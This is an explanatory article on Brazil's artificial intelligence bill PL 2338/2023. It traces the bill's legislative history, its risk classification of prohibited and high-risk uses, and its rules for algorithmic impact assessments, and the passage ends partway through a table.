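# Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Bill (PL 2338/2023) and Its Requirements for Risk Testing

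## What the bill is and where it stands in Congress

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would give Brazil its first general law on artificial intelligence. It would set duties for anyone who builds or deploys an AI system, give rights to the people those systems affect, and create a national structure for oversight. Much of the bill sets out who must assess a system's risks, when they must do so, and what obligations they then have to the public. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Almost two years later, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has still not voted on it, so no one has to comply with it yet.

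The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a register of national AI policies. Its entry *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026) lists the concerns behind the bill as discrimination, privacy, transparency and accountability for what algorithms do. It also names the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as one of the drafters' models.

The most obvious similarity between the two is that they regulate by risk. How strict the rules are depends on what people use a system for and how badly it could hurt someone, much more than on the technology inside it. A program that suggests films and one that screens job applicants may work in much the same way, but a bad film suggestion does little harm, while a bad screening decision can keep someone from getting a job. A risk-based law therefore mostly leaves film suggestions alone and imposes duties on job screening.

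Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018), already applies to some uses of AI. It governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data, and it lets people request a review of decisions that a machine alone has made about them using that data. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the LGPD and would coordinate AI regulation under the new bill. The LGPD does not cover harm caused by AI systems that don't use personal data.

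### How a bill gets through Congress

A Brazilian bill starts in one house and goes to the other for review, under article 65 of the Constitution. If the reviewing house approves the text as it stands, the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. If the reviewing house rejects it, the bill dies. And if the reviewing house amends it, the bill goes back to where it started, and that house has the last word. (It is a fairly narrow last word: the first house can accept or refuse the changes, but it cannot write new ones of its own.)

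Because PL 2338 started in the Senate, senators can reject any changes the Chamber of Deputies makes, even a complete rewrite. That possibility has affected the bill's progress over the last year more than any single clause has.

### From a list of principles to a bill about risk

The Chamber acted on AI before the Senate did. In 2021 it passed PL 21/2020, a bill by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck that mostly described what good AI policy should look like, and sent it to the Senate. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), a draft report that Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote for the Senate's AI committee, summarises the bill's ten articles. They define AI, set out objectives, foundations and principles, give guidelines to public authorities, and leave the actual regulation to bodies with expertise in each sector.

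In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills on the same subject. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (the top court for federal law outside constitutional matters), chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. The commission sat from 30 March to 7 December that year. By Gomes's count, it heard 54 speakers in twelve public hearings, received 103 written submissions, and held a two-day international seminar with panels on topics including risk-based regulation techniques. Its final report was more than nine hundred pages long and ended with a draft law.

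In May 2023, Pacheco introduced that draft as PL 2338, largely unchanged from the jurists' version. It had 45 articles and already contained the core of the present bill. Companies would make a preliminary assessment of a system's level of risk, the law would ban some uses and attach extra duties to others, and companies would have to report serious incidents to the authorities. This is the version that circulates in full in English, so anyone who looks for the bill in English will probably find a text that the Senate has since replaced.

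PL 21/2020 set out principles, such as respect for human dignity, and an inspector would struggle to show that a company had broken one. PL 2338 adds required assessments, and an inspector could much more easily check whether a company had carried one out before putting a product on sale. The requirement is also much easier to object to, because assessments cost money.

### The Senate's drafts of 2024

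In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee to consider all its pending AI bills together, with Carlos Viana as chair and Gomes as rapporteur. That autumn the committee heard 83 speakers in fourteen sessions, on subjects from farming and finance to elections and cybercrime. Gomes produced his draft report in June 2024, and the text changed considerably after that.

The official history of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), records that Gomes read out a revised version on 4 July. On 9 July, Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the committee put the matter off the same day. In September it held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice. The five speakers included a vice-president of a Washington trade association for technology companies and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of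 Industry. Three more versions followed, on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. The committee approved the last of them the same day and asked for urgent treatment on the floor.

The full Senate voted five days later. Senators had filed more than 240 amendments in all, 45 of them after the committee's vote. Senators withdrew some of those 45, and the Senate rejected the rest. It passed the committee's text with only an adjustment to the wording of article 44. Approval was broad, but four senators (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) recorded votes against the bill. Some later accounts wrongly call the vote unanimous. The version that passed, the Senate text, is the one people in Brazil now argue about.

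When the Senate approved PL 2338, it also archived PL 21/2020, a shorter bill that the Chamber had passed in 2021 and that required far less of companies. The Chamber is therefore reviewing a bill that displaced its own. Many of the deputies who served in 2021 have since left, so the earlier bill doesn't prove what the Chamber thinks today, but the Chamber still seems unlikely to approve the Senate text without scrutiny.

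### Why the Chamber has not voted

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. In May, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee, a temporary body that examines one bill in place of the usual series of standing committees. Congresso em Foco (2025), a news site that covers Congress, reported that Luísa Canziani would chair the committee, Aguinaldo Ribeiro would be its rapporteur, and its first meeting would be on 20 May. Motta chose Ribeiro, who had steered Brazil's tax reform through the Chamber, which suggests that Motta expected a long negotiation. Special committees usually have a period of forty plenary sessions to finish their work, and the Chamber can extend it.

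A year later, Motta and Ribeiro agreed on a timetable that set the rapporteur's final opinion for 19 May 2026 and a plenary vote for 27 May, but neither happened on schedule. In early June, Motta was aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a plenary vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June, he ruled out a vote that week. By mid-July, the plan was to wait until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In late August, the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported that the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and that there was no date for a vote.

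*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports three reasons Motta gave on 9 June for postponing the vote. Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the plenary's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. In Brazil, a bill that the president has marked as urgent blocks most other votes in a house if that house has not voted on it within 45 days. The headline of Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also gave agreement with the Senate as Motta's condition for going ahead.

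The talks with the Senate look like the most important of the three. A blocked agenda eventually clears, and the unfinished report may be more a result of the delay than a cause, since a rapporteur has little reason to publish a text while party leaders are still bargaining over it. But the Senate has the last word, so deputies who cast awkward votes to soften or toughen the bill could see senators restore the old wording a few weeks later. That gives the Chamber a reason to wait for a deal. Reaching one is slow, however, because both houses have to agree before either votes.

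TozziniFreire's explanation overlaps with Motta's and adds to it. The firm blames political deadlock, the electoral calendar, and a lack of consensus on "sensitive provisions", which it does not name. Copyright is very probably one of them. The Senate text would make AI developers pay rights holders for works used to train their models, which sets publishers, musicians and news organisations against technology companies. The dispute was still going on in August 2026, when experts and government representatives at a debate asked for a law that protects journalism and copyright without holding back innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). All sides can support that request because it does not settle who pays whom. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay comes from copyright.

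Some of the other disputes directly concern risk testing. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' summary of the special committee's eleventh public hearing, one speaker wanted the preliminary assessment to become compulsory and simpler, with a method settled within two years. The existing text treats the assessment as good practice. The speaker also argued for a central regulator alongside the sectoral ones, and for extending the bill's lighter treatment of start-ups to smaller town governments. Each of these changes would require amending the Senate text.

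The executive sent Congress a complementary bill in December 2025 to set up the supervisory system, and by October 2026 the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to PL 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). As rapporteur, Ribeiro has to address the attached proposals in the same opinion as the main bill.

In October 2026 Brazilians elected a president, every member of the Chamber and two-thirds of the Senate. Deputies mostly campaign in the months before such an election, which is enough to explain the inactivity on the bill from July to October, but not the delay in May and June, when the Chamber's leaders had announced dates but had no text to vote on.

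### December 2026 and the next Congress

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won another term, but he will face a Congress further to the right from February, so his government has tried to pass what it can before then. It is unclear whether the AI bill is among its top priorities. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November that the government had made AI regulation a priority for the end of the year. But *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos* (Verenicz, 2026), published the same month, reported that the government was concentrating on online betting, a debt-relief programme called Desenrola, and the regulation of big technology companies. *Desenrola, big techs e bets* (Alves, 2026), also from November, listed the same three priorities and added the 2027 budget. The government probably wants the AI bill to pass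 but gives several other measures higher priority.

On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business before the recess begins on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) puts the budget first. *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that people expected the voting to unblock both the budget and big-tech regulation.

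The big-tech bill that the Chamber passed that week is easy to confuse with the AI bill, but it is separate and does not determine what PL 2338 would require of AI systems. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) describes its purpose as increasing competition and stopping large platforms from favouring their own products. The big-tech bill has now gone to the Senate.

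The Chamber could still vote on PL 2338 before the recess. It can take a bill straight to the plenary under its urgency procedure, which it approved for sixteen bills on 2 December. But the bill seems very unlikely to become law by the end of the year. By 22 December, either the Chamber would have to pass the Senate text unchanged, after eighteen months of discussing how to change it, or both houses would have to approve an amended text.

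The bill will remain pending after the legislature ends. Article 105 of the Chamber's internal rules shelves most pending proposals when a four-year legislature closes, but it exempts those that came from the Senate, as PL 2338 did. The special committee will dissolve, however, because temporary committees end with the legislature. On 1 February 2027 the new deputies will take their seats and elect the Chamber's president, who will have to decide how to restart the work and whether Ribeiro should continue to lead it. In *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026), JOTA, a news company that covers Brazilian law and politics, expects AI regulation to return to the government's agenda in Lula's new term and lists getting a legal framework for AI through the new Congress among the challenges ahead.

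## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk

The Senate text of PL 2338 defines only two risk categories, excessive risk (banned) and high risk (allowed, with extra duties). Most systems would fall into neither and would have few obligations. To find out what the bill would require of it, a company would use article 1 and articles 12 to 16 to check first whether the law covers its system, then whether the law bans the system's purpose, and then whether the use is on a list of high-risk uses.

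Many of the reasons for these rules are on record. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December 2024 explains which amendments he accepted and includes a full draft of the bill, which changed somewhat before the committee approved it.

### What falls outside the law

Article 4 defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes a spam filter that has learned from old emails, but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column, because adding involves no inference.

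Article 1 of Gomes's draft exempts a person's private, non-commercial use of AI, systems developed and used only for national defence, and services that merely store or carry data for AI systems. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still cover that work, and tests in real conditions have to comply with the AI law itself. A company could therefore train and test a diagnostic tool on stored scans without coming under PL 2338, but a trial on patients in a ward would have to comply with it.

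This exemption means the bill mostly regulates AI once it reaches the public. A laboratory could build a very capable model and keep it in research for years without having to complete an assessment under PL 2338.

Some senators wanted to exempt more systems. In support of amendment 231, Senator Esperidião Amin pointed out that a lot of AI runs inside factories or has nothing to do with people, such as the software that controls fuel injection in cars. The Senado Federal's plenary record shows that the amendment failed along with the others filed on the floor. This probably made little difference to industry, because fuel injection is not on the high-risk list and the duties on unlisted systems mostly concern the people those systems affect.

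### The preliminary assessment

A company whose system falls under the bill needs to determine the system's risk level. Article 12 lets it do this through a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that requires no outside tester and takes place before the system goes on the market or into use. The company compares the system's purpose with the prohibited uses in article 13 and the high-risk uses in article 14.

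Under article 12, a company "may" carry out this assessment. The authorities treat doing so as good practice, which can count in the company's favour when they set penalties and can give it priority in conformity assessment (a formal check that a product meets the required standards). Gomes's draft also lets the company use the result as evidence that it complies with the law. A deployer (a company that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit) can ask the developer for the information it needs for the assessment.

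The 2023 version of the bill required the assessment for every system. Gomes made it optional in 2024, citing respect for economic freedom.

Some senators thought Gomes had not loosened the rules enough. In *Emenda Nº* 171, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed adding the words "of a voluntary nature" to article 12. He argued that the draft was ambiguous, because article 25 required companies with high-risk systems to submit the preliminary assessment with the algorithmic impact assessment, a compulsory analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights. He also wanted to delete a paragraph that lets sectoral regulators waive the preliminary assessment, because a voluntary assessment needs no waiver. Gomes rejected this amendment and three others on the two assessments because he had, he said, already loosened the rules considerably. But Jesus was right that the waiver is odd. It is still in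 the Senate text and looks like a leftover from the version that made the preliminary assessment compulsory.

Others want to restore the duty. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies from a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, proposes requiring every company to carry out the assessment. The coalition argues that companies need it to understand which rules apply to them, and that a duty would not slow innovation because article 1 exempts research and development. It would let regulators simplify or waive the assessment for small companies and start-ups, but would still hold them to the full duties for high-risk products. It worries that large groups could otherwise leave risky development to small firms and buy them afterwards.

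CGI.br, the multisector committee that helps steer internet policy in Brazil, also wants to replace "may" with "must". It argues that risk-based regulation moves some of the work of finding and managing risks from the state to companies, so it is contradictory to excuse companies from looking for those risks. It has a small assessment in mind, in which the company checks its system against the legal lists at some point in development, perhaps using a template from the regulator. CGI.br would allow simpler versions for smaller companies and low-impact systems, but its proposed wording drops the waiver.

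### What happens if a company never classifies its system

A company can skip the assessment without breaking any rule, but it still has to meet the high-risk duties if they apply. Under Article 14, a system is high risk because of what people use it for, whether or not anyone has classified it. A developer that sold software for prioritising ambulance calls without assessing it would owe the same duties as a competitor that had documented its risk level. The bans also apply whether or not a company has done an assessment.

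A company that skips the preliminary assessment loses the credit for good practice. It also cannot petition a sectoral regulator to argue that its system is not high risk, because Gomes's draft requires the company to attach the assessment to its petition. The draft also lets a sectoral regulator require a company to carry out the assessment or hand it over, and lets the ANPD reclassify a system after hearing from the company.

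A regulator cannot ask questions about a system it does not know exists. If nobody has classified the system, the regulator may first hear of it through a complaint or an accident, after the system has already hurt someone.

A compulsory assessment would only partly fix this, because neither the Coalizão nor CGI.br proposes that companies send in the result automatically. But a regulator could ask for the document and penalise a company that had none. Careful companies will probably do the assessment anyway. *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide from FIEMG, the Minas Gerais state industry federation, advises businesses to prepare their internal processes now and describes documented self-assessment as the way they will classify their systems. A legal duty would therefore mostly affect companies that would otherwise not check. Because the check CGI.br describes is light, the case for making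 it compulsory seems stronger than the case against, at least if regulators can exempt trivial systems.

### Prohibited uses

Article 13 bans the development, implementation and use of AI systems for the following:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm their own or other people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to induce such behaviour;
- assessing people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime or reoffending;
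- enabling people to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, or making it easier to create;
- scoring by public authorities, where they rank people by social behaviour or personality to decide their access to goods, services or public policies, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them;
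- identifying people remotely and in real time from their faces or other biometric features in places open to the public, with exceptions.

The ban on autonomous weapons appears to apply to police forces and private companies but not the armed forces, because Gomes's draft exempts systems that exist only for national defence.

The first four bans apply to systems whose "purpose" is the harmful use, and the Coalizão wants to delete that word. It argues that intent is hard to prove, and that the current wording would allow a tool that generates child abuse images as long as nobody built it for that. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, read the bans more broadly. One of their examples of a banned product is a chatbot that imitates characters and encourages harmful behaviour, and they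 mention a 14-year-old in the United States who died after using such a chatbot compulsively. But companies don't usually build companion chatbots to hurt their users, so the bans would cover this example only if courts looked at a system's effects rather than its maker's intentions. The Coalizão's narrower reading fits the wording better. Another paragraph of article 13 partly makes up for this limit on the bans by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. The maker of an image generator who took no precautions could break that rule without intending any harm.

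CGI.br would also ban systems for making sexual images of anyone who has not consented. The current ban protects only children and adolescents. CGI.br cites a 2025 survey by Safernet Brasil, an online safety organisation, that found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes with 72 victims in ten Brazilian states, and another study that found that over 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes are women.

### The exceptions for live facial recognition

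Article 13 allows real-time biometric identification in public places in four situations:

- for a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there is reasonable evidence that the person took part in the offence, no other means of proof is available, and the offence is not a minor one;
- to search for crime victims or missing people, or where there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
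- to catch people in the act of committing crimes that carry more than two years in prison, if the authorities tell a judge immediately;
- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictions that a court has ordered.

Police could use the exception for arrest warrants to justify scanning faces in a busy station all day. There are always outstanding warrants, and to find one wanted person, a camera system has to compare every passing face with its list. A separate paragraph requires the use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official has to review what the algorithm infers. How much those limits would restrain the police depends on how strictly judges apply them.

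The Coalizão wants a complete ban on live identification for public security. It argues that the exceptions legalise much of what Brazilian police already do, and that false matches harm Black people most. One of its examples is a man wrongly detained at a stadium after a facial recognition error.

The coalition also complains that the bill does not give the permitted uses a risk level. This looks like a gap, since the biometric item on the high-risk list covers only emotion recognition. However, Zanatta and Rielli report that the bill separately requires an algorithmic impact assessment when public authorities use biometric identification. The police would therefore have to assess the system's effects, though it is unclear whether the other high-risk duties would apply.

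### The high-risk list

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses. The table groups them by field and shows the conditions that narrow them.

| Field | High-risk uses | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates; deciding on promotion or dismissal; evaluating performance and behaviour | None specific to this item |
| Education | Selecting students; evaluating academic progress; monitoring students | The system must be a determining factor in selection, and evaluations must be decisive for progress; monitoring purely for safety does not count |
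| Essential services | Deciding who can get or keep essential public or private services, including welfare; prioritising emergency calls | The service must be essential |
| Health | Helping with diagnoses and medical procedures | There must be a relevant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| Infrastructure and transport | Safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and traffic control; autonomous vehicles in public spaces | There must be a relevant risk to physical integrity; infrastructure systems must meet further conditions, including being decisive for the outcome |
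| Justice and policing | Helping judges investigate facts and apply the law; searching large datasets for criminal patterns; judging the credibility of evidence; predicting offences from profiles | For judges, there must be a risk to individual liberties and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks do not count |
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Systems that only confirm a specific person's identity do not count |
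| Borders | Deciding who may enter the country | None specific to this item |

Gomes's draft also has a general exemption. A use is not high risk if the system is an intermediate technology that does not influence or determine the result, or if it performs only a narrow procedural task.

A university could use an AI ranking as one input among several and argue that the ranking was not a determining factor in selecting students. An employer could not make the same argument, because the item on work does not require the system to be a determining factor, and the general exemption does not cover systems that influence a result. Job applicants would therefore have somewhat stronger protection than university applicants.

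The infrastructure item is the hardest to satisfy. The system must create a relevant risk to people's physical integrity and a relevant risk of interrupting essential services "in an unlawful or abusive manner", and it must also be decisive for the outcome or for access to the service. If a water network's control software fails by accident, the interruption may not be unlawful or abusive. A strict reading could therefore exclude ordinary malfunctions, which are probably most people's main worry about AI in a water network.

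Conditions like these reflect a view that some senators pressed during the debate. One amendment in the Senado Federal's files called for the law to focus on particular applications and on the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than on whole settings and themes, as article 14 did. That makes sense, because a hospital can use AI for tasks as different in risk as reading scans and ordering bed linen. But each condition also gives a company another reason to conclude, in an assessment nobody else has to see, that its product is not high risk.

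Crime prediction appears on both the prohibited and high-risk lists. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending, while article 14 allows, as a high-risk use, investigations in which administrative authorities use profiles of individuals to predict offences. It is difficult to tell which article would cover a given system. The Coalizão wants to resolve this by moving the high-risk item to the prohibited list, and it would also prohibit most emotion recognition. It would return credit scoring to the high-risk list, because discrimination in scoring can deny people credit they need to exercise other rights.

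### How regulators could change the list

Article 15 allows the SIA, the proposed national system of AI regulators, to identify new high-risk uses. It has to consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and at least one criterion from a list must apply. In Gomes's draft, these criteria include:

- unlawful or abusive effects on people's rights and on their access to public or essential services;
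- a high potential for damage or illegal discrimination, or a history of causing harm;
- significant effects on vulnerable groups, or harm to the development of children and adolescents;
- how reversible the harm is;
- a lack of transparency that makes the system hard to supervise;
- significant risks to health, or systemic harm such as damage to cybersecurity;
- the extent and probability of the risks, weighed against the expected benefits.

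A regulator could probably fit most worrying uses under at least one of these criteria, so the procedure is the bigger constraint. Under article 16, regulators must allow public participation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis before making a new classification. They must also explain its legal consequences, give companies a transition period, and hear the industries it affects.

Within the purposes in article 14, sectoral regulators could list which applications in their industry count as high risk and which do not. The health regulator Anvisa, for instance, might decide that software for reading X-rays is high risk but software for scheduling them is not. The ANPD would issue general guidance and publish the combined list.

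Several senators wanted to restrict regulators' power to add uses to the high-risk list. Gomes kept the list open, reasoning that a fixed list would go out of date and would give companies with equally risky but unlisted uses an unfair advantage over competitors that had to comply. He accepted that regulators should have less discretion, and he strengthened their duty to justify additions. CGI.br also supports an open list, provided that regulators give technical reasons for each addition. According to Zanatta and Rielli, there was pressure to relax article 15, possibly with support from the federal government, but regulators kept the power to add uses.

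### Why social media algorithms came off the list

Until the start of December 2024, the draft treated certain AI systems in internet applications as high risk. The Coalizão, which wants them classed as high risk again, describes them as systems that select, recommend and distribute content on a large scale to maximise the time people spend on a service. Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas filed amendments to remove the item, and Gomes agreed on 3 December. He said that the item was too generic, that its imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors, and that nobody should be able to use the law to restrict freedom of expression.

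At that point, regulators could still have added social media algorithms later, because the criteria in article 15 included risk to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and the democratic process. Gomes had defended this criterion in his report. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news outlet, reported that he then removed it at the opposition's request, as part of the deal that got the bill through committee. One person it interviewed thought the removal might make little difference, since information integrity remained among the bill's foundations.

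Article 77 probably matters more. Marcos Rogério had proposed that only a specific law could regulate how AI moderates and recommends content online. Gomes rejected the proposal on 3 December, but the Senate text contains a similar rule. According to CGI.br, article 77 means that regulating content moderation systems would require separate legislation, even if the systems harm freedom of expression. CGI.br wants the article deleted so that regulators can consider the question.

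The Coalizão argues that classifying these systems as high risk is different from regulating platforms, because the duties concern how the AI works. It says automated moderation performs poorly in some languages, can discriminate, and can influence people's behaviour, with particular risks for children and elderly people. Its proposed wording covers only systems that pose relevant risks to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. This is narrower than covering all internet applications, but a regulator would still have to decide which recommendations threaten free expression, which is the kind of decision the senators did not want a regulator to make.

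Gomes's case is weaker for children. He also rejected an amendment that would have made large-scale content distribution high risk on services that children use, arguing that article 13 already protects minors. But the protection he cited is the ban on sexual abuse material, which would not stop a feed from keeping children awake late at night.

### What applies to everything else

Some obligations still apply to systems on neither list. Article 5 gives people a right to know when they are interacting with AI, a right to privacy and data protection, and a right not to face unlawful discrimination, including having discriminatory biases corrected. Systems for vulnerable groups must use language that suits the users' age and abilities. CGI.br points out that other Brazilian laws already contain most of these rights, so the extra burden on a low-risk system is small. The bill sets separate duties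 for general-purpose and generative models.

Under the bill, only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, contest a result and ask for human review. FIEMG's guide acknowledges that a system not listed as high-risk can still affect someone significantly, but it defends the limit because human review of every automated decision would be expensive. The LGPD partly fills this gap, since it already gives people the right to have fully automated decisions reviewed.

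### An example: a tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a software company in São Paulo builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it to hire cashiers.

The tool fits PL 2338's definition of an AI system because it infers a ranking from data. The bill does not apply while the company trains the tool on old CVs in its own offices, but the LGPD does because CVs contain personal data. If the supermarket tries the tool on real applicants before the launch, the bill applies because this is a test in real conditions.

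The company may then carry out a preliminary assessment. It would start with the prohibited uses, which do not include ordinary ranking tools. But if the supermarket also asked for a score showing how likely each applicant was to steal from the till, based on their personality and past behaviour, that would probably fall under the ban on predicting crime, which is not limited to the police.

Without the theft score, the company moves on to article 14. The item on work covers recruitment, screening and the evaluation of candidates, so it covers the tool. Even if a human recruiter makes the final choice, the tool influences the result, because a recruiter with 400 applications will probably start at the top of the ranking and may never reach the bottom. The general exemption therefore does not apply, and the tool is high risk. The software company has duties as its developer and the supermarket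 has duties as its deployer, even if neither of them did the preliminary assessment.

Suppose the tool no longer ranked applicants and only converted their CVs into a standard format, passing all of them to the recruiter in the order they arrived. This looks like a narrow procedural task, so the tool would no longer be high risk. If the company wanted confirmation, it could file a petition with its preliminary assessment attached. Recruitment has no obvious regulator, so the petition would probably go to the ANPD, which covers activities without a sectoral regulator. The company would still have to protect the applicants' data and make sure the tool did not discriminate, for example by garbling foreign names or dropping career breaks from the converted CVs.

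## What an algorithmic impact assessment must contain

PL 2338's main requirement for high-risk systems is an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 4 defines it as an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights, together with measures to prevent, reduce and reverse harm and to increase benefits.

Articles 25 to 28 of Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024 set out the assessment duty. These articles probably passed much as he had written them, because the main changes he announced to the committee two days later concerned online speech and generative AI (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024).

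### Who does the assessment, and when

Article 25 requires the developer or deployer that places the system on the market to carry out the assessment, according to each one's role. Both may have to assess the same product. For the CV-ranking tool, the software company would cover how it built and trained the tool, and the supermarket would cover how its recruiters use it.

Senator Laércio Oliveira, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, argued that only developers should have to carry out the assessment. He wrote that deployers often lack the technical knowledge, and that developers keep much of the relevant information secret for good commercial reasons. As a fallback, he suggested holding deployers responsible only for changes they make. Gomes accepted the amendment in part, and the wording about each company's role seems to be the compromise.

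As Oliveira pointed out, a supermarket can't examine a model whose workings its supplier keeps secret. But the supplier doesn't know who applies for jobs at the supermarket, or whether the recruiter reads the top 20 CVs or the top 200, and both affect who gets hired. The draft therefore lets each company ask the others for the information it needs, and article 18 requires them to give reasonable technical access and help. A supplier can still refuse to hand over trade secrets, and the draft has no procedure for settling such disputes.

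Article 25 is also poorly worded for deployers. A supermarket that buys a finished tool for its own recruiters could argue that it has not placed anything on the market. A regulator would probably reject that argument, because the article refers to systems whose "use" is high risk and article 18 lists separate duties for deployers. The Chamber could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as a developer. If the supermarket started using the CV tool to decide which cashiers to dismiss, it would take on the software company's duties for that use. Three senators filed amendments to exempt deployers that only change a system's purpose. Gomes rejected the amendments because a new purpose can change the level of risk even if the software stays the same.

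The company must do the assessment before launch and keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use, updating it at least whenever the system changes significantly. Three overlapping provisions in the draft give both the ANPD and the sectoral regulators a say in how often updates are due, so a company could end up with two timetables. If a company discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights after launch, it must immediately inform the sectoral regulator, the other companies in the chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

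### What the company has to write down

At a minimum, the bill requires the company to record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures it has taken to reduce the risks, and how effective those measures are.

The benefits here are benefits to people's rights. Saving a recruiter three days of reading helps the supermarket but probably doesn't count, while judging every applicant by the same criteria might count.

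Effectiveness is the most demanding item, because it is hard to know how well a measure works without comparing results before and after it. But the draft does not require the comparison to be numerical. It also sets no method, metric or pass mark, and does not require an outside auditor. Zanatta and Rielli read it as letting companies devise their own methods, provided they cover the minimum.

A private company could conclude that serious risks remain and launch its system anyway without breaking article 25. Article 17 separately requires companies to ensure that their systems are safe and respect people's rights, so a regulator could still act against the company for breaching article 17, but not for the assessment's findings.

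Regulators would have to supply most of the detail. The ANPD, working with the other members of the SIA, could issue binding rules on procedures and requirements for assessments. It would draw on guidelines from the CRIA, a proposed council for cooperation between regulators. Sectoral regulators could add criteria for their own industries, relax the duty in some cases, and set different criteria for small companies and start-ups.

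Congress has good reason to leave the method out of the law. A hospital needs to know how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, while an employer needs to know whom a hiring tool leaves out, and Congress would struggle to write a single test for both. But until the regulators publish their rules, two companies could assess the same product in different ways and reach opposite conclusions without either being clearly wrong.

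Article 34 still lets regulators accredit outside organisations to check whether companies meet their duties, though no company has to hire one. Article 49 lets the ANPD audit a high-risk system, or order an audit, when it needs to check compliance. The ANPD can also order an algorithmic impact assessment under article 12 if it gives reasons. These checks happen only if a company or regulator chooses them, whereas a compulsory audit before launch would apply to every company.

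### Who sees the assessment

Developers must share their assessments with the sectoral regulator, under rules yet to be issued. Zanatta and Rielli expect those rules to specify when sharing is necessary, which could narrow the duty. The sharing clause does not mention deployers, so the supermarket might not have to share its own assessment unless a regulator asked for it.

Article 28 makes the assessment's conclusions public, except for trade secrets, and article 44 requires the ANPD to put the public documents in an open database. But the draft doesn't define "conclusions", so a company could publish either a page of test results or a paragraph stating that it had found the risks acceptable.

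The draft also doesn't settle who decides what counts as a trade secret. A developer has an obvious case for protecting its source code. The case for hiding the rates at which a tool selects men and women is much weaker, since a competitor could not use them to copy the product, but a company with embarrassing results might still try to hide them. Secrecy restricts the public more than the regulator, because the ANPD can audit a system as long as it keeps what it learns confidential. The LGPD already gives the ANPD a similar power to audit data processing for discrimination when a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision.

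The people a system affects have no right to take part in the assessment. The draft lets regulators decide when public participation is necessary. An earlier version gave workers a right to participate, but Gomes removed it in November 2024 at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to Zanatta and Rielli.

Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wants a broader right that covers everyone affected by a high-risk system and both kinds of assessment. Civil society organisations could exercise it on people's behalf, and companies would have to invite vulnerable groups to take part. This would delay launches, and companies may not want to show unfinished products to outsiders. But a shop workers' union could probably tell a software company things about cashiers' careers that its engineers would not learn from CVs. A regulator could limit the burden on companies by requiring consultation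 only for systems that affect many people.

### Tests, records and measures

Article 18 lists further duties for high-risk systems. Companies must meet them with "reasonable efforts" and in line with the state of the art, and sectoral regulators can relax or waive them. The table shows the duties that matter most for testing, along with article 8's rule on human oversight.

| Subject | Who | What the draft requires | Type of duty |
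|---|---|---|---|
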